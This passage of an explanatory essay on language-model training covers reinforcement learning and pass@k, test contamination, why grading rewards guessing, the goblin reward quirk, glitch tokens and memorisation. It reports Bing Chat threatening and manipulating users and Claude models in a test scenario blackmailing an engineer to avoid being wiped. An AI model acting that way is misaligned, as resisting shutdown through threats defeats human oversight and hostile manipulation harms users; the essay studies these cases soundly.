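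The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on card images made the model overfit and underfit at once. Each training answer contained many tokens of reasoning and few that named the cards, so the model may have overfitted the reasoning without learning to identify the cards. They did not test this hypothesis.

The quality of the chosen answers also matters. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's output (distillation) sometimes match or outperform models trained with reinforcement learning.

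### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In the invented example of the 5% share, accuracy rose almost sixfold although the model learned nothing new about arithmetic. Yue and colleagues argue that real models mostly improve in the same way. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, to compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose that before reward-based training, a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0.1%.

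| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of a 2024 school competition, a smaller base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

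By contrast, a model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. The researchers conclude that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning only selects among those the base model already has.

With enough attempts, a model can also get the right number by luck. The team therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. The solution with the two cancelling errors suggests that such checks can accept flawed solutions. Their evidence that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions is more limited, since it covers only two problems.

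*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) narrows the dispute with an argument about how errors compound over a long solution. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. The model solves the problem in 0.0037% of attempts and has a less than 1% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. It can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

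*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides some direct evidence of such gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, though the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. The paper describes the newly solved problems as completely beyond the base model's reach, which goes too far, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. More convincingly, when training used only problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts, the model overtook the base model on difficult tests that allowed 256 attempts per problem.

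A plausible explanation for the losses is that the model makes a limited number of attempts in training, so it may settle on a wrong approach before it ever produces the right one. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses should therefore be concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves.

Other work does not settle the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned to combine skills from pre-training, but says it is unclear whether they can learn entirely new ones. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the effect depends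 on the problem. Reinforcement learning mainly makes models more reliable on problems the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond those.

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim by Yue and colleagues. In the fairly short training runs they studied, on models with at most 32 billion parameters, most of the improvement came from making existing solutions more frequent. Their results do not establish whether much longer training would change this. Recent commercial models with far higher scores have had much more reward-based training. For someone who asks a question once and cannot check the answer, a model that is right 45% of the time is far more useful than one that is right 3% of the time, regardless of how either would perform with 256 attempts.

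### Gains from contaminated tests

Some reported gains from reinforcement learning do not come from better reasoning. Several teams found that Qwen models improved on mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama models hardly benefited. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced this to contamination of Qwen's training data with test problems.

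When given the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular set of 500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and correctly answered 53.6% without seeing the rest. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%. On a test from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model completed no questions.

A random reward can help a model recall such answers because GRPO limits how far training can shift a token's probability at once, often to 20% up or down. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, and it restricts how far the probability can fall, so random changes raise the probability on average. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and small random changes seldom reach either. Memorised answers consist largely of high-probability tokens,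 so these answers gain the most probability.

Part of the apparent gain came from the usual test wrapping each question in a chat format that the base model had not learned, which lowered its initial score. Without the format, the base model did about as well as the model trained with rewards.

The team then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and repeated the training. Correct rewards improved the Qwen model steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers ruined its performance. The comparison does not fully isolate contamination, because long sums differ from the word problems in MATH-500. New word problems of the same kind would have been a stricter test. But together with the completed questions, these results are good evidence that the gains from random rewards came largely from recall.

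With correct rewards, the Qwen model also did better on the new problems than the best of 16 attempts by its base model. This is some evidence against the view that training adds nothing, but 16 attempts are few, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers.

Contamination may also have made the base models look more capable than they were. Yue and colleagues mostly used Qwen2.5 models, and their tests included MATH-500 and the 2024 competition, so the base models may have memorized some of the problems they "could already solve". But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in a Llama model and in programming, so recall is unlikely to explain the whole result.

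### When guessing pays

If a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why chatbots still state falsehoods with confidence. In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

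The problem begins in pre-training. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Post-training could teach the model to say that it does not know, but most tests penalise such answers.

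Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, its expected score is 60 + 40 × 0.25 = 70. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60. Guessing raises the expected score but produces an average of 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability p then expects

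p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

| Required confidence | Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it admits not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 60 |

In a study of ten popular tests, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such tests to choose and advertise models, so they have little reason to prefer a cautious model.

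The same arithmetic applies in reinforcement learning. If one of eight attempts is a lucky guess and the other seven are wrong or say "I don't know", the guess gets an advantage of 2.65 and each "I don't know" gets −0.38, so training makes the honest answer less likely.

Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy when answers are marked only right or wrong. They do not show by experiment how much of a real model's guessing comes from this marking, or that new marking rules would stop it. Developers also use other rewards, and the paper cites several post-training methods that have reduced false statements. The paper's argument is strongest for models that developers train and select mainly by right-or-wrong marks.

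### Overfitting to the rewarded tasks

Rewards help most with two of the failures on multi-step problems described earlier, slips and badly chosen methods, because attempts with fewer slips and better methods receive higher rewards. They also lead a model to write down intermediate results, which makes it easier to combine two known facts. They do little about a missing fact, because there is hardly anything to strengthen if attempts contain the fact only by luck. A teacher's answer, by contrast, can supply it.

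A model can also overfit to its training problems. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Practised problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

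In the first 150 steps, the model improved about equally on the practised problems and the new ones. In the next 300, it gained 16.4 points on the practised problems and only 3.2 on the new ones. The gap was growing, but the model was not yet overfitting by this measure, because its accuracy on new problems with one attempt was still rising. With 256 attempts, however, it had become worse at new problems from the same source. Someone who needed a wide range of solutions would therefore have had reason to stop training early, which they would have missed by measuring only one-attempt accuracy.

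Training can also be narrow in the kinds of task it covers. A model trained mainly on questions with checkable answers may learn to always give an answer. It will do well on new questions that developers grade the same way, so by the strict definition it has not overfitted. But the habit is a fault when people ask questions the model cannot answer and a wrong answer harms them more than being told it doesn't know.

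## Whether odd outputs are rewarded behaviour or training failures

In February 2023, Microsoft let early users try Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine, and some of them soon shared hostile and lovesick replies. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot kept declaring its love for him and, as Fortune (2023) reported, told him his spouse didn't love him. When testers corrected its claim that the year was 2022, it told them to "change their attitude". Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) reports that it also claimed to be spying on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, which it almost certainly could not do, and vowed revenge on a student who had uncovered some of its instructions. It sometimes called itself Sydney, the developers' code name for the project.

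Replies like these are odd outputs, meaning strange, recurrent ones that nobody intended. They started a dispute about what had happened in training. Some people thought the model had learned an advanced behaviour because training rewarded it. Sceptics answered that a model that failed simple problems could hardly have learned anything advanced, and that its training had probably failed.

### The argument from weak reasoning

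The sceptics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the replies were an advanced behaviour that the model learned because training rewards it, the training must have been thorough.
2. Thorough training would also have produced simple multi-step reasoning.
3. Bing Chat could not do simple multi-step reasoning.
4. So its training was not thorough, and the replies were more likely a training failure.

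The first premise is true only if the behaviour is hard to learn, and a hostile persona may not be. Axios notes that such models learn from vast amounts of human text, which is full of feelings and disorders. In novels and forum threads, an angry message often gets an angry or wounded answer, so a model that predicts one has a lower loss. Because the tone affects many words in the answer, making angry words even slightly more probable lowers the loss, so the habit is easy to learn in small steps.

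Pre-training reinforces some behaviours far more strongly than others, contrary to the second premise's assumption that training improves them all together. Suppose quarrels make up 0.5% of the training tokens and matching their tone lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.20, while two-step inferences make up 0.01% and mastering them would lower the loss there by 2.50. Matching the tone would then lower the average loss by 0.001, and mastering the inferences would lower it by 0.00025. A model could therefore imitate quarrels well long before it learned the inferences.

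More training does not always help either. After up to 500 passes over the data, some of Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-graph models still chose the first step no better than chance. The task is small and artificial, but the result is a direct counterexample to the second premise.

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Another Fortune article (2023) mentions users who got wrong answers to financial calculations and to questions about the current year. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the search engine invented financial figures when comparing companies. Most of these errors have little to do with multi-step reasoning. A model whose training text ends before 2023 has no information showing that the year has changed, and an invented figure may come from a misread web page.

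The essay *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* took the opposite view, calling Bing Chat "extremely intelligent" and citing its answer to a tricky question that a user had posted on Reddit. A single answer is weak evidence too, because people tend to share the most striking ones.

Microsoft later confirmed that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4. In the tests described earlier, the released version of GPT-4 failed most two-hop questions without written steps but got nearly all two-digit sums right with written steps. If Bing's version was similar, the third premise is true of some multi-step problems but not others.

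The conclusion is only that a training failure is "more likely", so one could restate the argument in terms of probability. Weak reasoning would then be evidence of a failure only to the extent that it is more common after failed training than after successful training. Suppose 90% of the badly trained chatbots of the time reasoned poorly, and so did 80% of the well-trained ones. Someone who had thought both explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of a failure from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. Weak reasoning was so common in early 2023 that it was little evidence of what caused a love letter.

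### Bad fit or faithful imitation

People who doubted that Bing's training had failed argued that underfitting was unlikely because users' messages resembled the dialogues that developers train chatbots on. They also argued that an overfitted model should give repeated, uniform answers, whereas Bing's replies varied.

The first point makes one kind of failure less likely, because the input was of a kind the model had trained on. It does not rule out underfitting, since a model can miss a regularity even in text it has often trained on. The replies are better evidence against underfitting, because they were fluent and picked up on what the user had written, and a model that had not learned how people quarrel would not quarrel convincingly.

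The second point treats repetition as a sign of overfitting, which is doubtful. A model can overfit without repeating anything word for word, so varied answers don't rule out overfitting. Repeated answers can also have other causes. Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that Bing "can become repetitive" in chats of 15 or more questions. A model can get into such a loop because its earlier replies are part of the text it continues. Reward-based training can also make answers more uniform, because it strengthens whatever scores well.

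A third possibility is that the model fitted its training text well and imitated the quarrels and romances in it. Microsoft's explanation suggests this. The company wrote that long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Willison quotes the writer Dan Sinker making the same point about tone: "If you start getting testy, it gets testy."

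Imitation and overfitting should produce odd outputs at different rates. If 5% of heated dialogues in new text contain a threat, a model that imitates faithfully will produce threats in 5% of such dialogues, while a model that produces them in 40% has learned to make threats more often than its source text justifies. No such comparison exists for Bing Chat, and it would be hard to make because Microsoft had adapted the model to its search engine after pre-training.

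Bing's replies were a training failure in the sense that Microsoft did not want them. The sceptics' argument, though, is about whether the model learned its training data badly. Unwanted replies do not by themselves show this, because even a model that imitates human text perfectly will sometimes write things its developers do not want. Some observers suspected that Microsoft had skipped much of the reinforcement learning from human feedback that ChatGPT had received. If so, the later training was incomplete and the model fell back on what it had successfully learned in pre-training.

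Anthropic tested this kind of explanation on its own Claude models. In an invented scenario, a model reads emails which reveal that a man is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models of the Claude 4 family often threatened to expose him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
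- Claude had learned something in other parts of its training that generalised badly to this situation.
- Safety training had not covered such situations, so Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as stories about AI often go.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as expected if its good behaviour was tied to the character it had been taught to play. Training a model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, which were not specifically about blackmail, significantly reduced misconduct in the researchers' test scenarios. A larger collection of stories and documents about how Claude should behave cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

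The stories show that pre-training expectations affect the behaviour. They don't prove that those expectations caused it, because good examples might also counteract a habit learned from a badly designed reward. To test the first two explanations, Kutasov and colleagues continued reinforcement learning, and behaviour improved. But they used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they barely tested whether rewards for completing other tasks had encouraged ruthlessness. Their evidence against the second explanation is therefore weaker than their evidence for the third.

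Imitation is also the most plausible explanation for Bing Chat's odd replies, because it accounts for their variety, their fluency and the way they followed the user's tone. It doesn't require assuming an advanced hidden behaviour or a bad fit. The explanation is unconfirmed, though, and three odd outputs with better-understood causes show how different the alternatives can be.

### An accidental reward for goblins

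OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming until mentions rose further with GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as high with this personality as without it. But the instructions for "Nerdy" asked for playful language, so the instructions could have caused the difference.

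For the same reinforcement learning tasks, OpenAI then compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. If the words had no effect on the score, that should happen in about half.

Repeated training can turn a slight preference like this into a frequent behaviour. Suppose each round of training is 20% more likely to reinforce an answer that mentions a goblin than one that doesn't. The odds of a goblin then rise by a factor of 1.2 per round. If 0.1% of answers mentioned a goblin at the start, about 4% would after 20 rounds and about 60% after 40.

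The reward applied only when the instructions asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and other creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had carried over to those answers. It also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which directly strengthens the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

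OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool. The instruction, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

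The goblins do not fit the choice offered in the Bing dispute. Training rewarded them, but they were not an advanced behaviour, and OpenAI did not want them. The fault was in what the reward measured, not in the optimiser. Weak reasoning would not have been a useful clue either, because the tic appeared in some of the strongest models of their time.

### Tokens that hardly occurred in training

Other odd outputs come from a lack of training. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported that some tokens made OpenAI's models behave strangely. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied with "distribute". A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions answered one such request with "You're a jerk" and others with "I can't hear you" or nonsense spelled out letter by letter.

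The researchers found the first of these tokens by accident while examining embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in its vocabulary and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that had caused trouble, which left 374 problem tokens. They called 241 of these "merely confused", such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics", and about 133 "truly weird".

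Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the weird tokens had hardly occurred in training. Developers may build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection gets its own token even if it is rare in the second. Many of the weird tokens looked like fragments of online shops, game logs and Reddit threads, which OpenAI may have left out of the training text. The network learns how to use a token as input only from passages that contain it. If there are almost none, the token's embedding stays close to meaningless, and the later layers receive numbers they were not trained to process.

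*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) studied such glitch tokens across many models and describes them as present in the vocabulary but nearly or fully absent from training. Because OLMo's training text is public, the paper's indicators of under-training could be checked there against how often each token occurred. The paper's verified cases in GPT-2 do not include SolidGoldMagikarp. GPT-2 and GPT-3 use the same vocabulary but were trained on different text, so a token can be well represented in one model's training text and almost absent from the other's.

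This is a training failure in the ordinary sense, but it isn't underfitting by the strict definition, because the training data contained too little about these tokens for the model to learn from. It resembles the failures under distribution shift described earlier.

The insults came from a model with almost no information about its input, so hostile output does not prove that training rewarded hostility or that the model had learned an elaborate persona. This matters for the dispute over Bing, but Bing's hostile replies answered ordinary sentences and fitted the conversation, so missing training on particular tokens is unlikely to explain them.

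### A scanning error that models repeat

A model can also learn an error in its training text too well. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two articles from the 1950s. Scanning software had read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase later appeared in Iranian papers, probably for an unrelated reason, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

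The researchers gave language models snippets of the original articles to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while GPT-2 and BERT, an earlier model from Google, did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. Snoswell and colleagues identified Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as the most likely source, based on what is known about the models' training data.

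The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is weaker evidence for this source than it looks. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so GPT-2 might have failed to store the phrase even if its training text had contained it. A better test would compare models of the same size, trained with and without the faulty pages. The prompts also came from the original articles, so the results show that the models had memorised the faulty text, but not how often a model would use the phrase when asked to describe a microscope.

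The optimiser worked correctly here. The faulty scan was part of the training text, so predicting it accurately lowered the loss. As in the earlier example of the bridge's date, the model overfitted only if copies had made the error more common in training than in new text. Outsiders cannot check this for these models.

### Finding the cause

These cases suggest four ways to investigate an odd output. The table lists the result to expect for each cause.

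| Test | A reward caused it | The model imitates its training text | The model had too little training on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt and vary it | The same feature turns up in answers to unrelated prompts | The output follows the wording or tone of the prompt | Answers vary widely or ignore the request |
| Search the training data | High-scoring answers contain the feature more often than low-scoring ones | Documents contain the phrase or similar scenes | The input is rare or absent |
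| Compare checkpoints | The output becomes more common during reward-based training | The output is already there after pre-training | The output fades once the model has trained on the input |
| Change the training and repeat it | The output fades without the reward | The output fades without those documents | The output fades when developers add examples of the input |

Repeating the prompt, or resampling, is the easiest test and usually the only one outsiders can run. It shows how common an output is. A reply that occurs once in 10,000 chats will occur about 100 times in a million, which is enough to attract heavy news coverage. If researchers repeat a prompt 300 times and never see the reply, they can be 95% confident that its rate for that prompt is below about 1%.

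The variation between answers is also informative. Rumbelow and Watkins set the GPT-3 model to always choose the most probable token, which should give the same answer every time, but for one glitch token it wrote "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana". They suspect that several tokens had nearly equal scores, so tiny rounding errors decided between them. That would suggest the model had no clear preference, whereas a model reciting a passage or following a rewarded habit would have one. However, resampling cannot distinguish recitation from a rewarded habit, because both can produce the same words repeatedly.

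A search of the training data can distinguish rewarded behaviour from training failures if it covers the fine-tuning examples and scored answers as well as the web text. Finding the phrase is not enough to show that it was rewarded, since "goblin" occurs in many fairy tales. OpenAI's comparison was stronger because it held the task constant and measured which answers received higher rewards. For a persona, the exact words may not occur in the data, so researchers would have to search for similar scenes.

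Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training. Comparing them shows at which stage an output first appears, whereas a difference between two finished models is harder to explain because they may differ in size, data and rewards. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins across checkpoints, with and without the Nerdy instructions. But mentions could have risen together in both conditions because some other reward favoured whimsical language everywhere.

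To settle that question, developers would ideally start two training runs from the same checkpoint, identical except that one leaves out the suspected reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data at the same time, and its account gives no results for removing only the reward. The evidence that the reward started the tic is strong, but how much each later step contributed is less clear.

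Developers can stop an output without finding its cause. The Codex instruction could suppress the goblins without changing anything the model had learned. Anthropic had a similar problem with blackmail. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test brought its blackmail rate close to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

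Outsiders had little time even to resample Bing Chat's outputs, because Microsoft updated the service several times in the first days. They did get one rough comparison between versions. According to a third article from Fortune (2023), an earlier version had told a user in India, months before the launch, "You are irrelevant and doomed." A last-minute change is therefore unlikely to explain the hostility. But it's unclear which model ran that version, so the comparison doesn't show whether the hostility came from OpenAI's model or from Microsoft's training. A reader of a round-up by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz later complained that neither company had ever explained what went wrong. Microsoft had named long chats and the user's tone as triggers, but only the two companies have the data and checkpoints that could show why they had that effect.

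## Whether memorisation gets in the way of reasoning

A model's ability to recite a novel may be unrelated to its failure on a puzzle. But some researchers claim that models fail puzzles partly because they have memorised so much. If so, developers could improve models' reasoning by removing some of the memorised text.

Memorisation could interfere with reasoning by taking up parameters the model needs for it, or by leading the model to recall an answer it should have worked out. But if recall and reasoning depend on the same parts of the network, making a model forget what it memorised could also damage its reasoning.

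### The case for forgetting

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models rely too much on what they remember. He thinks people may benefit from their poor memories, which force them to look for general patterns. He wants developers to strip most factual knowledge out of a model and keep a "cognitive core" that would reason and look up facts as needed.

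The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in more detail in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that too much memorisation is "the enemy of abstraction". Gradient descent tends to settle on the nearest solution with a low loss. According to Branwen, this is usually a mixture of stored facts and shortcuts that predicts ordinary text well, including held-out text, but encodes the wrong algorithm. For example, a model could memorise the answers to common sums and learn rough rules for the rest. It would get most sums in ordinary text right and fail on unusual ones, which are too rare to affect the average loss much.

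Branwen also compares models with people. A language model can memorise a page after training on it once, which hardly anyone can do, yet it makes mistakes that people don't. Some savants could recite whole books but struggled to explain a proverb. These cases are weak evidence that memorisation gets in the way of reasoning, because there are only about a hundred well-described savants and most had other neurological problems that could explain the difficulty.

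As a remedy, Branwen proposes training a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, perhaps more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words. Developers would choose varied text and remove duplicates. They would then repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Large steps are meant to throw the model out of a memorised solution ("catapulting"), and small steps let it settle into a new one. Branwen expects the model to find general methods after many cycles, much as small networks do in grokking. Developers could then shrink the model and teach it facts.

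This proposal is untested. Branwen calls it speculative and says there is essentially no research on language models of that size, or on this kind of learning-rate schedule in large ones. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 10 trillion parameters could store 100 million words more than 10,000 times over, so the plan depends on strong regularisation, meaning measures that discourage a model from fitting details. The results of Varma and colleagues count against using so little text, because in the small networks they studied, whether a rule survived depended on the number of examples and not on the strength of weight decay, one such measure.

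The proposal would also be hard to refute at full scale. Branwen expects the model to do badly on ordinary tests until late in training, so a failed run would look like one that had stopped too early. The essay suggests a smaller experiment, which would be more informative. Researchers would train small models on arithmetic and check whether errors on the hardest problems fall faster under the new method than under the usual one.

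### Why models need to memorise rare cases

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) makes the best-known argument for the opposite view, that a model often has to memorise rare cases to predict new data as well as possible. Feldman measures memorisation with the counterfactual method described earlier, but compares the chances of a right answer instead of the losses.

Suppose a language forms most plurals by a rule but has 1,000 rare irregular nouns. Each makes up one in 10,000 nouns in ordinary text, so together they account for 10% of the nouns. A model trained on 10,000 nouns encounters each irregular noun once on average, but some will be missing and others will occur several times. The table compares a model that memorises every irregular plural with one that ignores any plural it has encountered only once.

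| Occurrences in the training text | Share of the irregular nouns | Model that memorises all | Model that ignores single examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | Wrong | Wrong |
| One | 36.8% | Right | Wrong |
| Two or more | 26.4% | Right | Right |
| Errors on all nouns in new text | | 3.7% | 7.4% |

A model that doesn't memorise single examples has twice the error on new text of one that does, even if both apply the rule perfectly to regular nouns. A better rule wouldn't help, because a model can't infer an irregular plural from the other nouns.

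Some of the odd plurals that occur only once may be misprints of regular nouns. *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, explains that a model in training cannot statistically distinguish mislabelled examples from useful rare ones. If the nouns are all equally common, memorising every odd plural helps when more than half of them are genuine and does harm when more than half are misprints. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, similarly warns about data with many errors.

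The survey reports that experiments on images and language, including those in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), support Feldman's theory, but that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. Feldman's argument also covers only some kinds of memorisation. It justifies storing rare facts, such as an irregular plural, but not storing the sentence in which the plural occurred or reciting a page word for word.

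It also does not show directly that memorisation helps reasoning. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument towards that claim, suggesting that a model can combine rare items once it has memorised them. This is plausible for two-hop questions, since a model cannot combine facts it has not stored.

### Learning facts by rote

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tested whether models can use facts they have learned by repetition. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of invented names separated by a meaningless token. After 20 passes, they trained it once on real questions about half of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" The model then answered 76% of questions about the other pairs correctly, up from 36% before it had trained on any questions.

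In a test with 100 invented facts about authors, learning the facts by rote did not tie the model to their original wording, and more repetition helped it answer reworded questions. It answered 35% of these questions correctly if it had first made three passes over the facts, 89% after six passes and 98% after ten. The last four passes helped even though the model could already complete every fact after six.

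The researchers also tested two-hop reasoning. The model first memorised who was whose mother. The researchers then added facts about where people had studied and trained it for 15 passes. It had to say where a given mother's child had studied, although no training text mentioned the mother and the place together. Accuracy was 14% without the initial memorisation and 36% after 20 passes of it.

That is a large difference, but accuracy stayed at 14% after 5, 10 and 15 passes and rose to 36% only at the last setting. When the model had to choose from 100 options, accuracy rose only from 8% to 16%, mostly in the first five passes. With both facts in the prompt, the model got 95% right. Wu and colleagues call their evidence on reasoning preliminary, and repeated training runs would show whether the jump to 36% is reliable. For now, the experiment gives stronger evidence that rote learning doesn't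 harm this kind of reasoning than that it helps.

### Removing the rarely used parts of a network

If memorised text gets in the way of reasoning, removing it should make a model reason better. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, came close to testing this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025).

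Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in a particular direction. For a small move of size δ away from a minimum, the rise is about

½ · curvature · δ²

A memorised passage is usually sensitive to small changes in the parameters, so its loss has high curvature in some directions, but these directions differ between passages. Suppose 1,000 passages depend on direction A, each with a curvature of 1, while one passage depends on direction B with a curvature of 100. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature is about 1 in direction A and 0.1 in direction B. A direction that is flat on average may therefore be essential to a few passages and useless to the rest.

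The researchers applied this to OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For several weight matrices, the tables of parameters by which a layer multiplies its input, they recorded the inputs and how sensitive the loss was to the outputs.
2. They found the main directions in which the inputs varied and the main directions in which the loss was sensitive to the outputs. Each pair of an input and an output direction defines one component of the matrix, and the components add up to the whole matrix.
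3. They estimated each component's curvature as λ · μ, where λ measures the sensitivity of the loss in the output direction and μ the size of the inputs in the input direction.
4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this for two matrices in each of three upper layers, out of 32 layers in all.

The ranking itself needs no examples of memorised text, although the team used some to choose which layers to edit. The table gives some of the results.

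| Task | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Factual questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 76.0% | 72.0% |
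| Working out who is lying | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

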